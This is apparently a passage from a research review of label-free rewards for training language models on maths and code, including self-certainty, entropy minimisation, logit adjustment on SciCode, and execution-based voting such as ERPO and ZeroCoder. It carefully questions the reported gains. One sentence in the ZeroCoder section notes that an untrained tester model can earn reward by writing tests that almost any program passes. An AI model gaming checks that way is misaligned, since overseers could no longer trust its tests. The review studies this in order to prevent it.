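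| Benchmark | Single response | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Self-certainty, larger N | Majority vote, N = 8 | Majority vote, larger N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 49.1 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 26.3 |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.9 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 47.6 | 50.4 |

Self-certainty helps identify the correct response. With eight responses, selecting by self-certainty gives between half and three quarters of the accuracy gain from voting. But voting is more accurate in every comparison, and on three of the four benchmarks its lead at least roughly doubles with the larger number of responses. The tests also relied partly on answer extraction, because Kang and colleagues discarded responses without an extractable answer so that they could compare the two methods.

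One variant, which chose the answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty rather than the most confident response, performed badly. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 responses to 32.9% with 64, far below that of a single response. A likely reason is that averaging moves a common answer's score toward the middle of the range, while an answer that appears only once can have an extreme score. With 64 responses, there are more of these one-off answers, and some are both confident and wrong.

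Kang and colleagues tested code generation on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with tests, where exact majority voting is useless. Choosing the candidate with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both the Llama model and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and accuracy improved as the number of candidates, N, grew. The improvement with N is the stronger evidence that self-certainty tracks correctness, since a score unrelated to correctness would gain nothing from extra candidates. With the Llama model, a perfect selector, which would pick a correct program whenever there was one, still did far better.

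### Token probabilities and working code

In 2025, *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* reported correlations between a program's probability under the model and the share of tests it passed. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on LiveCodeBench, the correlations were 0.17 on easy problems, 0.11 on medium ones and 0.09 on hard ones. For an older open model, the correlation on easy problems was 0.02. Even a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in test results.

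In a larger comparison, *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families on 1,711 problems. It scored one greedy response per problem, so these AUROC values compare programs for different problems. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest value among the five models.

| | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51–91% | 48–57% | 21–45% |
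| AUROC, length-normalised probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| AUROC, average token entropy | 0.58–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.53–0.69 |
| AUROC, entropy at the least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Calibration error, length-normalised probability | 0.02–0.35 | 0.36–0.47 | 0.42–0.71 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest calibration error, on Python, but its AUROC there by the same measure was just 0.58. It solved 91% of the problems, so a score of 0.91 for every program would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking correct programs above incorrect ones. At the other extreme, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 24% of the SQL problems right with a calibration error of 0.71, which is consistent with an average confidence of about 0.95.

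According to Bouchard and colleagues, Spiess and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities were better calibrated for code than the confidence a model states in words. But *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that confidence from either source often fails to match whether code works.

None of these AUROC values measures how well confidence picks the better of two programs for the same problem. If code behaves like mathematics, the AUROC within a single problem would be lower. The best-of-N result on LiveCodeBench suggests that it is above chance, at least for self-certainty.

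### The last tokens carry most of the signal

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which tokens to count when measuring confidence. Confidence over the last few tokens of a response, especially those of the final answer, correlated best with accuracy. Early tokens showed little correlation. (The reward they define nevertheless averages over the whole response.)

Zhou and colleagues found much the same when they compared responses to the same question. For four of their five models, the tokens of the final answer gave the best ranking. The beginning of a response mainly indicated how hard the question was, which is of little use to GRPO.

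Measuring confidence by the probability of the final answer makes sense for a problem with a short answer. By the time the model writes its final number, its reasoning is finished, and any remaining uncertainty between 12 and 15 has to appear in the probability of that number. Most long outputs have no comparable place to measure confidence. A letter of advice may end with "I hope this helps", and a simulation script with a line that prints a variable. The model can assign those words a probability near 1 whether or not the advice is sound or the physics correct. Correctness might instead depend on a "not" in the second paragraph or the sign of one term in an equation, and the program measuring confidence has no way to locate it.

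Asking the model to finish with a one-line verdict would restore a final answer for some questions, such as whether to stop taking a drug today, but it wouldn't help with a short story. The model's confidence in that verdict also wouldn't measure errors in the explanation above it.

### Why length, style and boilerplate dominate long outputs

Without a final answer, a confidence reward has to average over all the tokens, and in a long text very little of that average concerns correctness. Suppose one word in a 500-token response decides whether the advice is right, and the model gave that word a probability of 0.5. That probability lowers the average log-probability by 0.69/500, or about 0.0014. Now suppose that stock phrases and formatting average −0.05 per token and ordinary prose averages −0.40. Increasing the share of stock phrases and formatting from 60% to 70% raises the average by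 0.035, about 25 times as much.

Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by type and found that punctuation and formatting, mathematical symbols and digits all had higher average confidence than ordinary words, in every model and on every measure. The later pieces of a word also scored higher than its first piece, because once a model has begun a long word there is often only one way to finish it. A bulleted list full of figures could therefore outscore the same advice in plain sentences. Filtering out the later pieces of words didn't consistently improve the ranking.

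Code has even more predictable text. Bouchard and colleagues suspect that SQL's narrow syntax produces high token probabilities whether or not the query is right, and they attribute the less informative scores on Java to its rigid boilerplate, such as class declarations. Their results support the idea that predictable tokens dilute an average. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, average token entropy gave an AUROC of 0.58, while entropy at the least certain token gave 0.77. Some of that advantage may come from program length, since a longer program has more chances to contain a very uncertain token and harder problems tend to need longer programs.

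Summing log-probabilities favours short responses, but averaging them can favour long ones. In Kang and colleagues' mathematics data, every measure they plotted except self-certainty gave higher scores to longer responses. Average log-probability also favoured responses that never reached an answer, many of which repeated themselves, because repeated text is easy to predict. A missing answer reveals this failure on a mathematics problem, but an essay has no final answer to look for.

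Correcting for length can remove useful information too. Ke, Zhou and Wu (2026), in *SCARL*, trained models on mathematics with a checker and used confidence only to adjust the size of each update. The average share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 57.1% when confidence was the summed log-probability, 56.4% without any adjustment, and 55.3% when confidence was the per-token average. Ke and colleagues explain that the per-token average gives a long, indirect response as high a score as a short, direct one. Brevity may be a sign of a sound solution in mathematics, but there is no obvious reason for it to be a sign of quality in a letter of advice.

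### Measurements by kind of task

None of these studies measures confidence on scientific code, or on long free-form answers graded by experts or against a reference. Bouchard and colleagues cite methods that score long texts one claim at a time, but a confidence reward gives the whole response a single number. Researchers could test whether that number tracks correctness without any training, by sampling eight responses to each prompt, having experts grade them without seeing the scores, and computing AUROC within each prompt.

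| Task | Ranking responses to different prompts | Ranking responses to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer that a program can extract | Better than same-prompt ranking in five reasoning models (Zhou and colleagues); AUROC 0.44 for one base model (Ghimire and colleagues) | Right response favoured in 59% of pairs (Taubenfeld and colleagues); close to chance for some models |
| Contest problems and database queries, scored by hidden tests or reference results | AUROC 0.53–0.76 for length-normalised probability (Bouchard and colleagues) | No AUROC; best-of-N by self-certainty beats greedy decoding on contest problems (Kang and colleagues) |
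| Scientific code | Not measured in these studies | Not measured in these studies |
| Reference answer, no matching rule | Not measured in these studies | Not measured in these studies |
| No reference answer | Not measured in these studies | Not measured in these studies |

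## What happened when confidence was raised on code, including scientific code?

Confidence training has raised scores on programming-contest problems, in the best case by nearly as much as training on test results. Nobody appears to have tried it on scientific code. The main related result on scientific code comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who changed how a trained model picks its tokens without changing its weights. The headline gain was four more problems solved out of 65.

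### Three ways to lower entropy

Agarwal and colleagues tested two training methods and one that works only while the model is generating text.

Entropy fine-tuning samples one response to each prompt and adjusts the weights to narrow the next-token distribution at every position in that response. It never compares responses, so it makes the model more confident in a wrong program as readily as in a right one. It used about a thirteenth of the computation of the reinforcement learning runs.

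Reinforcement learning does compare responses. Agarwal and colleagues ran it with two of the confidence rewards, token entropy and sequence log-probability.

Logit adjustment needs no training. Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. At each position, a program nudges every logit zᵢ in the direction that lowers the entropy H:

zᵢ ← zᵢ + η · pᵢ · (log pᵢ + H)

Here pᵢ is the token's current probability and η is the step size. A token's logit rises if log pᵢ is greater than −H and falls if log pᵢ is less. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy H of 1.03. With η = 1, their logits change by +0.168, −0.052 and −0.116, and the new probabilities are about 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17. The program takes 5 to 15 steps, stopping early if the entropy drops below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5, and then samples the next token. Without the threshold,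 the method would be close to greedy decoding.

As a control, Agarwal and colleagues used adaptive temperature, which lowers the temperature at each position until the entropy is roughly half what it was. Like logit adjustment, this makes the top token more likely, but it keeps all tokens in their original order, whereas logit adjustment can reorder those below the top one. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this reordering helps when the model is very unsure.

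### Training on contest problems

Agarwal and colleagues trained Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 25,000 programming prompts. They tested it on 180 problems from LeetCode and 511 from LiveCodeBench, and counted a problem as solved if the model's first program passed every test. The table gives the percentage solved. RLOO, a method related to GRPO, is the closest comparison because they also used it with the entropy rewards.

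| Training | Uses labels or tests? | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.1 | 18.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| RLOO | Yes | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| Entropy fine-tuning | No | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Sequence log-probability reward | No | 31.1 | 21.7 |
| Token-entropy reward | No | 29.5 | 24.5 |

The best evidence here is from LiveCodeBench, where the number of solved problems rose from 94 to 125 with token-entropy training. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the gap of 6.1 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). RLOO, which used the tests, solved only about 11 more problems than token-entropy training did.

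The LeetCode figures are much shakier. With the sequence log-probability reward, the model went from solving 47 problems to 56, a gain of 5 percentage points with a standard error of nearly 5. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that their method beat GRPO on LeetCode, but that isn't much of an achievement, because GRPO finished with 45 problems, two fewer than the model solved without any training.

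Entropy fine-tuning didn't help on LiveCodeBench, and two variants with a KL penalty did even worse, at 16.8% and 13.7%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's recent problems differ from the model's pretraining data, but that can't be the whole reason, since reinforcement learning with entropy rewards raised scores on the same problems. A simpler explanation is that only the reinforcement learning runs could compare several programs and favour those the model was more confident in.

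Two details of the setup make the gains harder to interpret. Eurus-2-7B-SFT had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, so these runs don't show what confidence training does to a base model. Also, the scores from before confidence training are labeled Qwen2.5-7B. If they belong to a model without that fine-tuning, some of the improvement came from the fine-tuning.

The early stopping relied on validation accuracy, which for code means running tests. It ended the reinforcement learning runs after 100 steps and entropy fine-tuning after 40.

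### The same training on Llama

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics only, and most of the benefit disappeared. These are average accuracies over the same five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 19.6 |
| RLOO, with answers | 43.9 | 25.6 |
| Entropy fine-tuning | 40.2 | 20.5 |
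| Sequence log-probability reward | 41.6 | 20.5 |
| Token-entropy reward | 42.9 | 19.9 |

On Qwen, the token-entropy reward achieved about 95% of the improvement that RLOO achieved using correct answers, but on Llama it achieved only about 5%. All three entropy methods lowered Llama's score on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, from 22.4% to between 18.4% and 19.1%.

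Llama could learn from these prompts, since RLOO added six points. Agarwal and colleagues think that it lacked some of the reasoning habits Qwen already had, which made its confidence a poor guide. (The methods also barely changed Qwen's accuracy at predicting individual people's values.)

### SciCode

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built mainly from scripts that scientists had written for their own research. It has 80 main problems, divided into 338 subproblems, from 16 subfields of mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Fifteen of the main problems are for development, and the other 65, with 288 subproblems, form the test set.

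Each subproblem requires one Python function, and later functions build on earlier ones. A main problem counts as solved only if every function in it is correct and the combined program works. Some tests compare outputs with those of a reference program, and others check them against known science, for example whether a simulated two-dimensional magnet changes phase at the right temperature.

In the standard setting, the model gets no scientific explanation and has to build on its own earlier functions. The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 4.6% of the main problems this way. When Tian and colleagues added background notes written by scientists, it solved 12.3%.

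Agarwal and colleagues report SciCode scores for the easier setting, with background notes. They ran only the generation-time methods on SciCode, not their contest-trained models, and they didn't train a model for confidence on scientific code. In the table, self-refinement means that the model rewrites its previous solution. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of problems.

| Model and method | Subproblems (%) | Main problems (%) | Main problems solved |
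|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary sampling | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| greedy decoding | 13.4 | 3.0 | 2 |
| self-refinement | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| adaptive temperature | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| logit adjustment | 16.7 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ordinary sampling | 25.4 | 4.6 | 3 |
| greedy decoding | 25.4 | 4.6 | 3 |
| self-refinement | 24.7 | 7.6 | 5 |
| adaptive temperature | 28.8 | 7.6 | 5 |
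| logit adjustment | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.6 | 7.7 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 12.3 | 8 |

Logit adjustment was not always the best method. With the 7B model, greedy decoding solved two main problems, while logit adjustment solved one. With the 32B model, adaptive temperature did better than logit adjustment on subproblems.

According to the abstract, logit adjustment lets the 32B model "match or exceed" GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on SciCode. This is true for main problems, where the 32B model solved one more than GPT-4o. But it solved about 78 subproblems, compared with about 102 for GPT-4o.

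### Three problems against seven

The 32B model's rise from 4.6% to 10.7% of main problems means it solved seven instead of three. A sign test is a simple way to judge such a difference. It counts only the problems that one method solved and the other didn't, and gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided if each method were equally likely to be the one that solved each problem.

In the most favourable case, logit adjustment still solved all three of the original problems and solved four more, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If it gained five problems and lost one, p is 0.22. To get below the usual threshold of 0.05 without losing any, it would have needed to gain six, for a total of nine solved.

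The 32B model's subproblem gain, from about 73 to 78, is no more certain. Even if the model lost none of the subproblems it had solved before, five gains give p = 0.06. The 7B model's rise from 33 subproblems to 48 is the most encouraging SciCode result, but switching to greedy decoding could also produce about six of those fifteen gains. Subproblems from the same main problem also aren't independent, because an error in the physics will tend to make a model fail several of them together.

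Greedy decoding is also the limit of sharpening one token at a time. The 32B model solved three main problems with ordinary sampling and three with greedy decoding. If the four extra problems are a real gain, either moderate sharpening works better than both none and the maximum, or the gain comes from reordering less likely tokens. Results on LeetCode don't favour the reordering explanation. Adaptive temperature, which can't reorder tokens, beat logit adjustment there for two of three models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adaptive temperature solved 31 problems, logit adjustment 26 and ordinary sampling 19.

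Agarwal and colleagues also describe a SciCode task that the 7B model solved only with logit adjustment. The program had to build a matrix and add random noise to every entry. With ordinary sampling, the model failed to add noise to the diagonal entries, a mistake it avoided with logit adjustment. Because this is a single chosen example, it doesn't show how often the method helps.

In one sentence of their abstract, Agarwal and colleagues report the SciCode result and claim threefold efficiency over self-consistency (majority voting at generation time) and sequential refinement. The threefold figure comes from AMC, a set of 83 math problems from school competitions, where logit adjustment matched a vote among four responses with a third of the computation. It couldn't have come from SciCode, because they consider voting inapplicable to scientific code.

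### Training on mathematics, testing on code

Zhao and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems using Intuitor, their self-certainty method, and then tested them on code. Code scores improved, which shouldn't have happened if the training had only raised the models' confidence in particular numerical answers.

These are the percentages solved on a later release of LiveCodeBench. GRPO had the correct answers to the mathematics problems.

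| Model | Before | After self-certainty training | After GRPO with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.8 | 35.6 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.6 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Zhao and colleagues highlight the 3B result, which they report as a 65% relative improvement on code, compared with none from GRPO. With the two larger Qwen2.5 models, GRPO and self-certainty scored within about a point of each other, so the advantage over GRPO doesn't seem to be general. Qwen3-14B, the strongest model before training, didn't improve on code.

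Part of the gain came from the model learning to write a program at all. Zhao and colleagues show the 3B model's responses to one problem during training. For the first 20 steps, it returned the empty template from the prompt, a comment marking where the code should go. By step 30 it wrote a faulty program, and by step 40 a correct one. Trouble with the format would also explain why the 7B model started with a lower score than the 3B model. Learning to answer is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model is more confident in its correct programs than in its incorrect ones.

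The trained models also began to explain their approach in words before writing code, which models trained with GRPO usually didn't do. Zhao and colleagues think this helped, and it may have, since planning can improve a program. A confidence reward would encourage planning if a plan makes the code that follows more predictable.

The 3B result depends heavily on the KL penalty. With a weight of 0.005, the model solved 15.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems, and with 0.01 it solved 13.0%. With 0.0001 it solved 9.0% and with no penalty 8.1%, both lower than before training. Accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed across the four settings, so someone who tuned the penalty on mathematics wouldn't have noticed the problem. (The main text gives the default weight as 0.005 and the appendix lists 0.0005, which could matter to anyone repeating the experiment.)

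Zhao and colleagues also trained the 3B model on 3,200 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, without tests. It scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same as after training on mathematics. This fits the idea that the model was mostly learning general habits, such as following the prompt and planning.

### Longer training on code

All these runs were short, lasting 50 steps for Codeforces and 58 for the small models' mathematics runs. Two of Intuitor's developers later took part in a longer test, reported in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 6,753 contest problems. They compared GRPO, which used the problems' tests, with four rewards that didn't: self-certainty, token entropy, length-normalised log-probability, and the gap between the probabilities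 of the two most likely tokens.

The confidence rewards did well at first. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy with the token entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached after 100. Accuracy then levelled off or declined with every confidence reward, and with self-certainty it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. When Jin and colleagues allowed longer responses at step 80, GRPO solved 17.9% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 14.7% for log-probability and 14.0% for token entropy.

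The models learned to write shorter responses, with the average falling from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while GRPO's stayed at around 5,300. These runs had no KL penalty, which Zhao and colleagues had found important for code, so adding one might have slowed the decline. Jin and colleagues consider the decline inevitable and recommend using confidence rewards only early in training, but it took the tests to show that this early stage ended at around step 30.

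Confidence training might still be useful as a warm-up before training with tests. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this in mathematics, where a pass of self-certainty training followed by a pass of GRPO reached 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes of GRPO. Jin and colleagues tried the same idea on code and found no significant benefit over starting GRPO from scratch.

### Scientific code in 2026

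These later experiments also used contest problems, not scientific code. SciCode is also a less reliable measure than it seemed in 2025. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists review all 65 main test problems. They found 263 defects, 192 of which make the tests reject correct solutions. One problem has no determinable answer, and 58 of the other 64 have at least one defect that makes the tests reject correct solutions.

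The most common defect in the scientific problems, with 77 cases, is that the tests require a convention the prompt doesn't specify. One problem is to compute a standard factorisation of a matrix into two others. Flipping the signs of one column in the first matrix and one entry in the second gives an equally valid answer, but the tests accept only one version.

Hu and colleagues corrected the benchmark and ran twelve frontier models on both versions, with background notes:

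| | Original SciCode | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Subproblems | 45–60% | 84–98% |
| Main problems | 9–27% | 69–92% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 92.2% of main problems. Without the notes, the scores of three strong models fell to between 52% and 66%.

The defects make the 2025 comparison between three problems and seven even harder to interpret. Sharpening makes a model more consistently use the convention it already uses most often, which can raise or lower its score on a defective problem without changing the quality of the science. Nobody has published a rerun of logit adjustment on the corrected version.

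According to Epoch AI, the SciCode scores it reproduces from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis count subproblems. The 60% that Claude Fable 5 scored on that leaderboard in July 2026 is therefore comparable with the 32B model's 27.1%, not its 10.7%. SciCode was part of Artificial Analysis' main index when Hu and colleagues wrote, but it isn't among the nine evaluations that the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists for version 5.0.1. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) covers a harder set of 100 scientific coding tasks and reports that the model beat expert solutions on 86 of them. The model had up to 12 hours to improve a working program before hidden tests scored it.

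The remaining mistakes suggest how confidence training would affect scientific code. In one SciCode problem, about a method for solving differential equations, the prompt specifies an unusual version of the equations. Without the background notes, all three models that Hu and colleagues examined used the textbook version instead. If a single model's rollouts also agree on the textbook version, a confidence reward would probably reinforce the error. In another problem, about nanoparticles held in place by light, the three models derived three mutually inconsistent formulas. As in mathematics, confidence training can remove scattered errors like these more easily than a shared one.

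## Can programs vote when there are no tests?

Agarwal and colleagues called majority voting inapplicable to scientific code because correct programs are seldom written alike. But a computer can run the programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. In 2026, several groups trained models on this agreement between outputs. The gains ranged from almost nothing to nearly as much as those from training on true tests, but none of the groups tried it on scientific code.

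Voting on the text of programs can also produce broken code. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) points out that when no program clearly wins the vote, the model that combines them may join fragments of several into code that doesn't run.

### Comparing what programs do

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, call their method functional majority voting. It has five steps:

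1. The model writes N programs for a problem.
2. A computer runs each program on K inputs and records the outputs. Nobody supplies the correct outputs.
3. It discards any program that crashes, runs out of time or prints something malformed on any input.
4. Each remaining program i receives the score S(i) = Σⱼ Σₖ 1[oᵢₖ = oⱼₖ], where j runs over the other programs, oᵢₖ is the output of program i on input k, and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.
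5. The program with the highest score wins.

The score gives partial credit, so two programs that differ on one unusual input still raise each other's scores on the rest. In training, the highest-scoring program's outputs serve as the answer key, and a rollout gets a reward of 1 if it reproduces all of them and 0 otherwise. A "pointwise" variant builds the key from the most common output on each input, so the full key may not match any single program's outputs.

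Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, have the model write the inputs as well. It reads the problem and produces ten inputs, called probes, one at a time, with instructions to make each one structurally different from the earlier ones. The example inputs in the problem statement join the set. The probe-consensus reward for program i is

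sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ 1[oᵢₖ ∈ Mₖ]

where Mₖ contains the most common output on probe k, or all the tied outputs if there is no single winner. The reward is therefore the share of probes on which a program gives a winning output. A program that crashes on a probe earns nothing for it and has no vote there.

### Five programs and three inputs

Suppose the task is to return the number of days in February in a given year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400, so 1900 and 2100 don't qualify. Program A applies the full rule. B, C and D check only whether the year is divisible by 4. E does the same but makes an exception for 1900.

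| Program | 2024 | 1900 | 2100 | Correct outputs | Functional score | Probe-consensus reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 5 | 0.33 | −1.75 |
| B, C, D (each) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 1 | 9 | 1.00 | +0.75 |
| E | 29 | 28 | 29 | 2 | 8 | 0.67 | −0.50 |

The most common output for every year is 29, which is wrong for both century years. Both methods give the lowest score to A, the only correct program, and reverse the true ranking. GRPO would train the model towards B, C and D, and away from A most of all.

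Easier inputs would hide the error without fixing it. On 2023, 2024 and 2025, all five programs agree, so every advantage is zero. In a real case from Xu and colleagues, the task was to add up powers of a number and print "inf" if the total exceeded a billion. Sixteen programs agreed on all ten probes, but two of them failed a hidden test whose total was 1,073,741,823, just over the limit. The probes' totals were far above or far below the limit.

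### Training on agreement

Launer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on half of LiveCodeBench and tested it on the other half. The share of problems it solved with a single program rose from 31.6% to 34.5%. The gain is weak evidence because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than those errors suggest, since the model was tested on the same problems both times.

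When Launer and colleagues trained on the full benchmark, single-program accuracy rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%. But the untrained model already reached 41.2% by voting among 64 programs, and training never raised that figure. The share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%. These results match what sharpening should do, which is to give a single response part of the benefit of a vote while eliminating rarer correct programs. Launer and colleagues attribute the limit to programs that agree on wrong outputs, but they didn't train a model on the true tests for comparison.

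Their experiment also had outside help. The inputs came from the benchmark, whose tests are designed to expose errors, and training continued until performance on a validation set levelled off. Voting may work less well when the model writes the inputs. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write both inputs and expected outputs and used them to choose among 32 programs, accuracy rose only from 26.0% to 29.1%. The model versions and selection rules differ, so the quality of the inputs may explain only part of the difference in results.

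Xu and colleagues compared their reward with tests, but only the public ones that come with each problem. They trained and evaluated on LiveCodeBench and hid the full test suite until evaluation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a single program and by at least one of 16.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, one | Qwen3-4B, any of 16 | Qwen3-8B, one | Qwen3-8B, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
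| None | 26.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO, probe consensus | 27.8 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, public tests | 33.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 37.1 |
| ERPO, probe consensus | 36.7 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 50.9 |

Agreement hardly helped when it was used directly as a reward. ERPO, the method in the paper's title, uses the same agreement scores to exclude the highest-scoring half of each group. It trains only on the rest, mostly by making those programs less likely. It also penalises the model if its entropy rises above a fixed ceiling. In the February example, ERPO wouldn't reward B, C and D, but it would still make the model less likely to write A.

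ERPO's large gain held up in three separate runs with the 4B model and carried over to three other contest benchmarks, where that model's average rose from 13.8% to 25.4%. Sharpening alone can't easily explain the gain, because one program from the trained model succeeds more often than 16 from the untrained one. Both models ran with their thinking mode switched off, so training may have brought back some of the longer reasoning they could already do.

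ERPO's advantage probably has more to do with keeping the model's programs varied than with the reason Xu and colleagues give. They argue that low agreement is good evidence of an error, while high agreement is poor evidence of correctness. With the 4B model, 92.0% of programs that scored 0.5 or less were wrong, but so were 44.2% of those with a perfect score. However, about 74% of all the model's programs were wrong. Relative to that rate, a low score divides the odds of being correct by about 4 and a perfect score multiplies them by about 3.6, so the two are about equally informative.

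### Grouping programs without running them

In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare the structure of programs instead of their outputs. They convert each program into a syntax tree, which represents how its statements and expressions fit together, and replace the names of variables and functions with standard placeholders. Programs with identical trees form a group, and one program from the largest group becomes the target. Half of a rollout's reward depends on how closely its text resembles the target, and the other half on whether it produces a code block and avoids repetition.

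The method is meant for prompts with typing errors, odd synonyms or loose paraphrases. The model first cleans up the prompt and writes 64 programs from the clean version to choose the target. It then trains on programs written from the original prompt. Across three benchmarks and three kinds of noise, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, 3.5 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. On clean prompts, the smallest model gained about 3 points. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the method with training on true tests.

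The grouping finds better programs. On clean prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the target passed the tests 65.2% of the time, compared with 55.1% for a random candidate. It's less clear that the vote produced the gains from training. When similarity to the target was the only reward, the smallest model's HumanEval scores changed by −2.4, +1.2 and +3.0 points on the three kinds of noise, compared with +2.5, +4.8 and +6.1 points with the full reward.

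Comparing syntax trees also splits votes that should count together. A loop and a recursive function can compute the same thing but have different trees, just as the same advice can be worded in two ways.

### One model that writes programs and tests

A vote over outputs never asks the model what the output should be. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, add this by training one model in two roles, as a coder and as a tester. For each problem:

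1. The coder writes eight programs, and the tester writes eight tests with expected outputs.
2. A computer runs every program against every test and records the passes in a table.
3. A selection rule picks the programs most likely to be correct. One rule takes those that pass the most tests. Another groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and picks the group with the strongest support.
4. The selected programs earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
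5. A test earns a reward if a selected program passes it, and a further reward for catching mutants, which are copies of that program with small deliberate faults.

This can let the correct program win in the February example. If the tester writes 28 as the expected output for 1900 and 2100, program A passes all three tests and wins under the first rule, although no other program gives the same outputs. If the tester writes 29 instead, programs B, C and D win again.

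Fan and colleagues trained three models on contest problems and averaged six scores from four code benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Model-written tests, tester not trained | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder without labels | 18.8–20.2 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.1–39.8 |
| ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
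| True solutions and tests | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

The ranges cover four settings of the selection rule. For the 7B model, the best setting gave 60% of the improvement that true tests gave, and the worst gave 5%. Two settings of the same rule scored 39.8 and 36.3, and someone without labels could not tell which to use. ZeroCoder comes close to the results of true tests on all three models only with the ten labelled problems, which it uses to adjust the selection rule before every step and to supply some true rewards.

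Training the tester seems essential. Without it, model-written tests lowered the scores of all three models. Even with the ten labelled problems, removing the reward for catching mutants cut the 7B model's average from 42.2 to 35.3. Without that reward, the tester can succeed by writing tests that almost any program passes.

### What the interpreter adds

Fan and colleagues argue that running code is a more objective guide than agreement within a model. They are partly right, because a crash on a valid input proves that a program is faulty, however confident the model was. Running two different-looking programs also shows whether they behave alike, which is hard to tell from their token probabilities.

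But running a program does not show what it should do. The interpreter shows that program B returns 29 for 1900, but the claim that 29 is right comes from the other programs or from a test, all written by the same model. Execution-based consensus therefore combines external feedback about behaviour with internal feedback about correctness.

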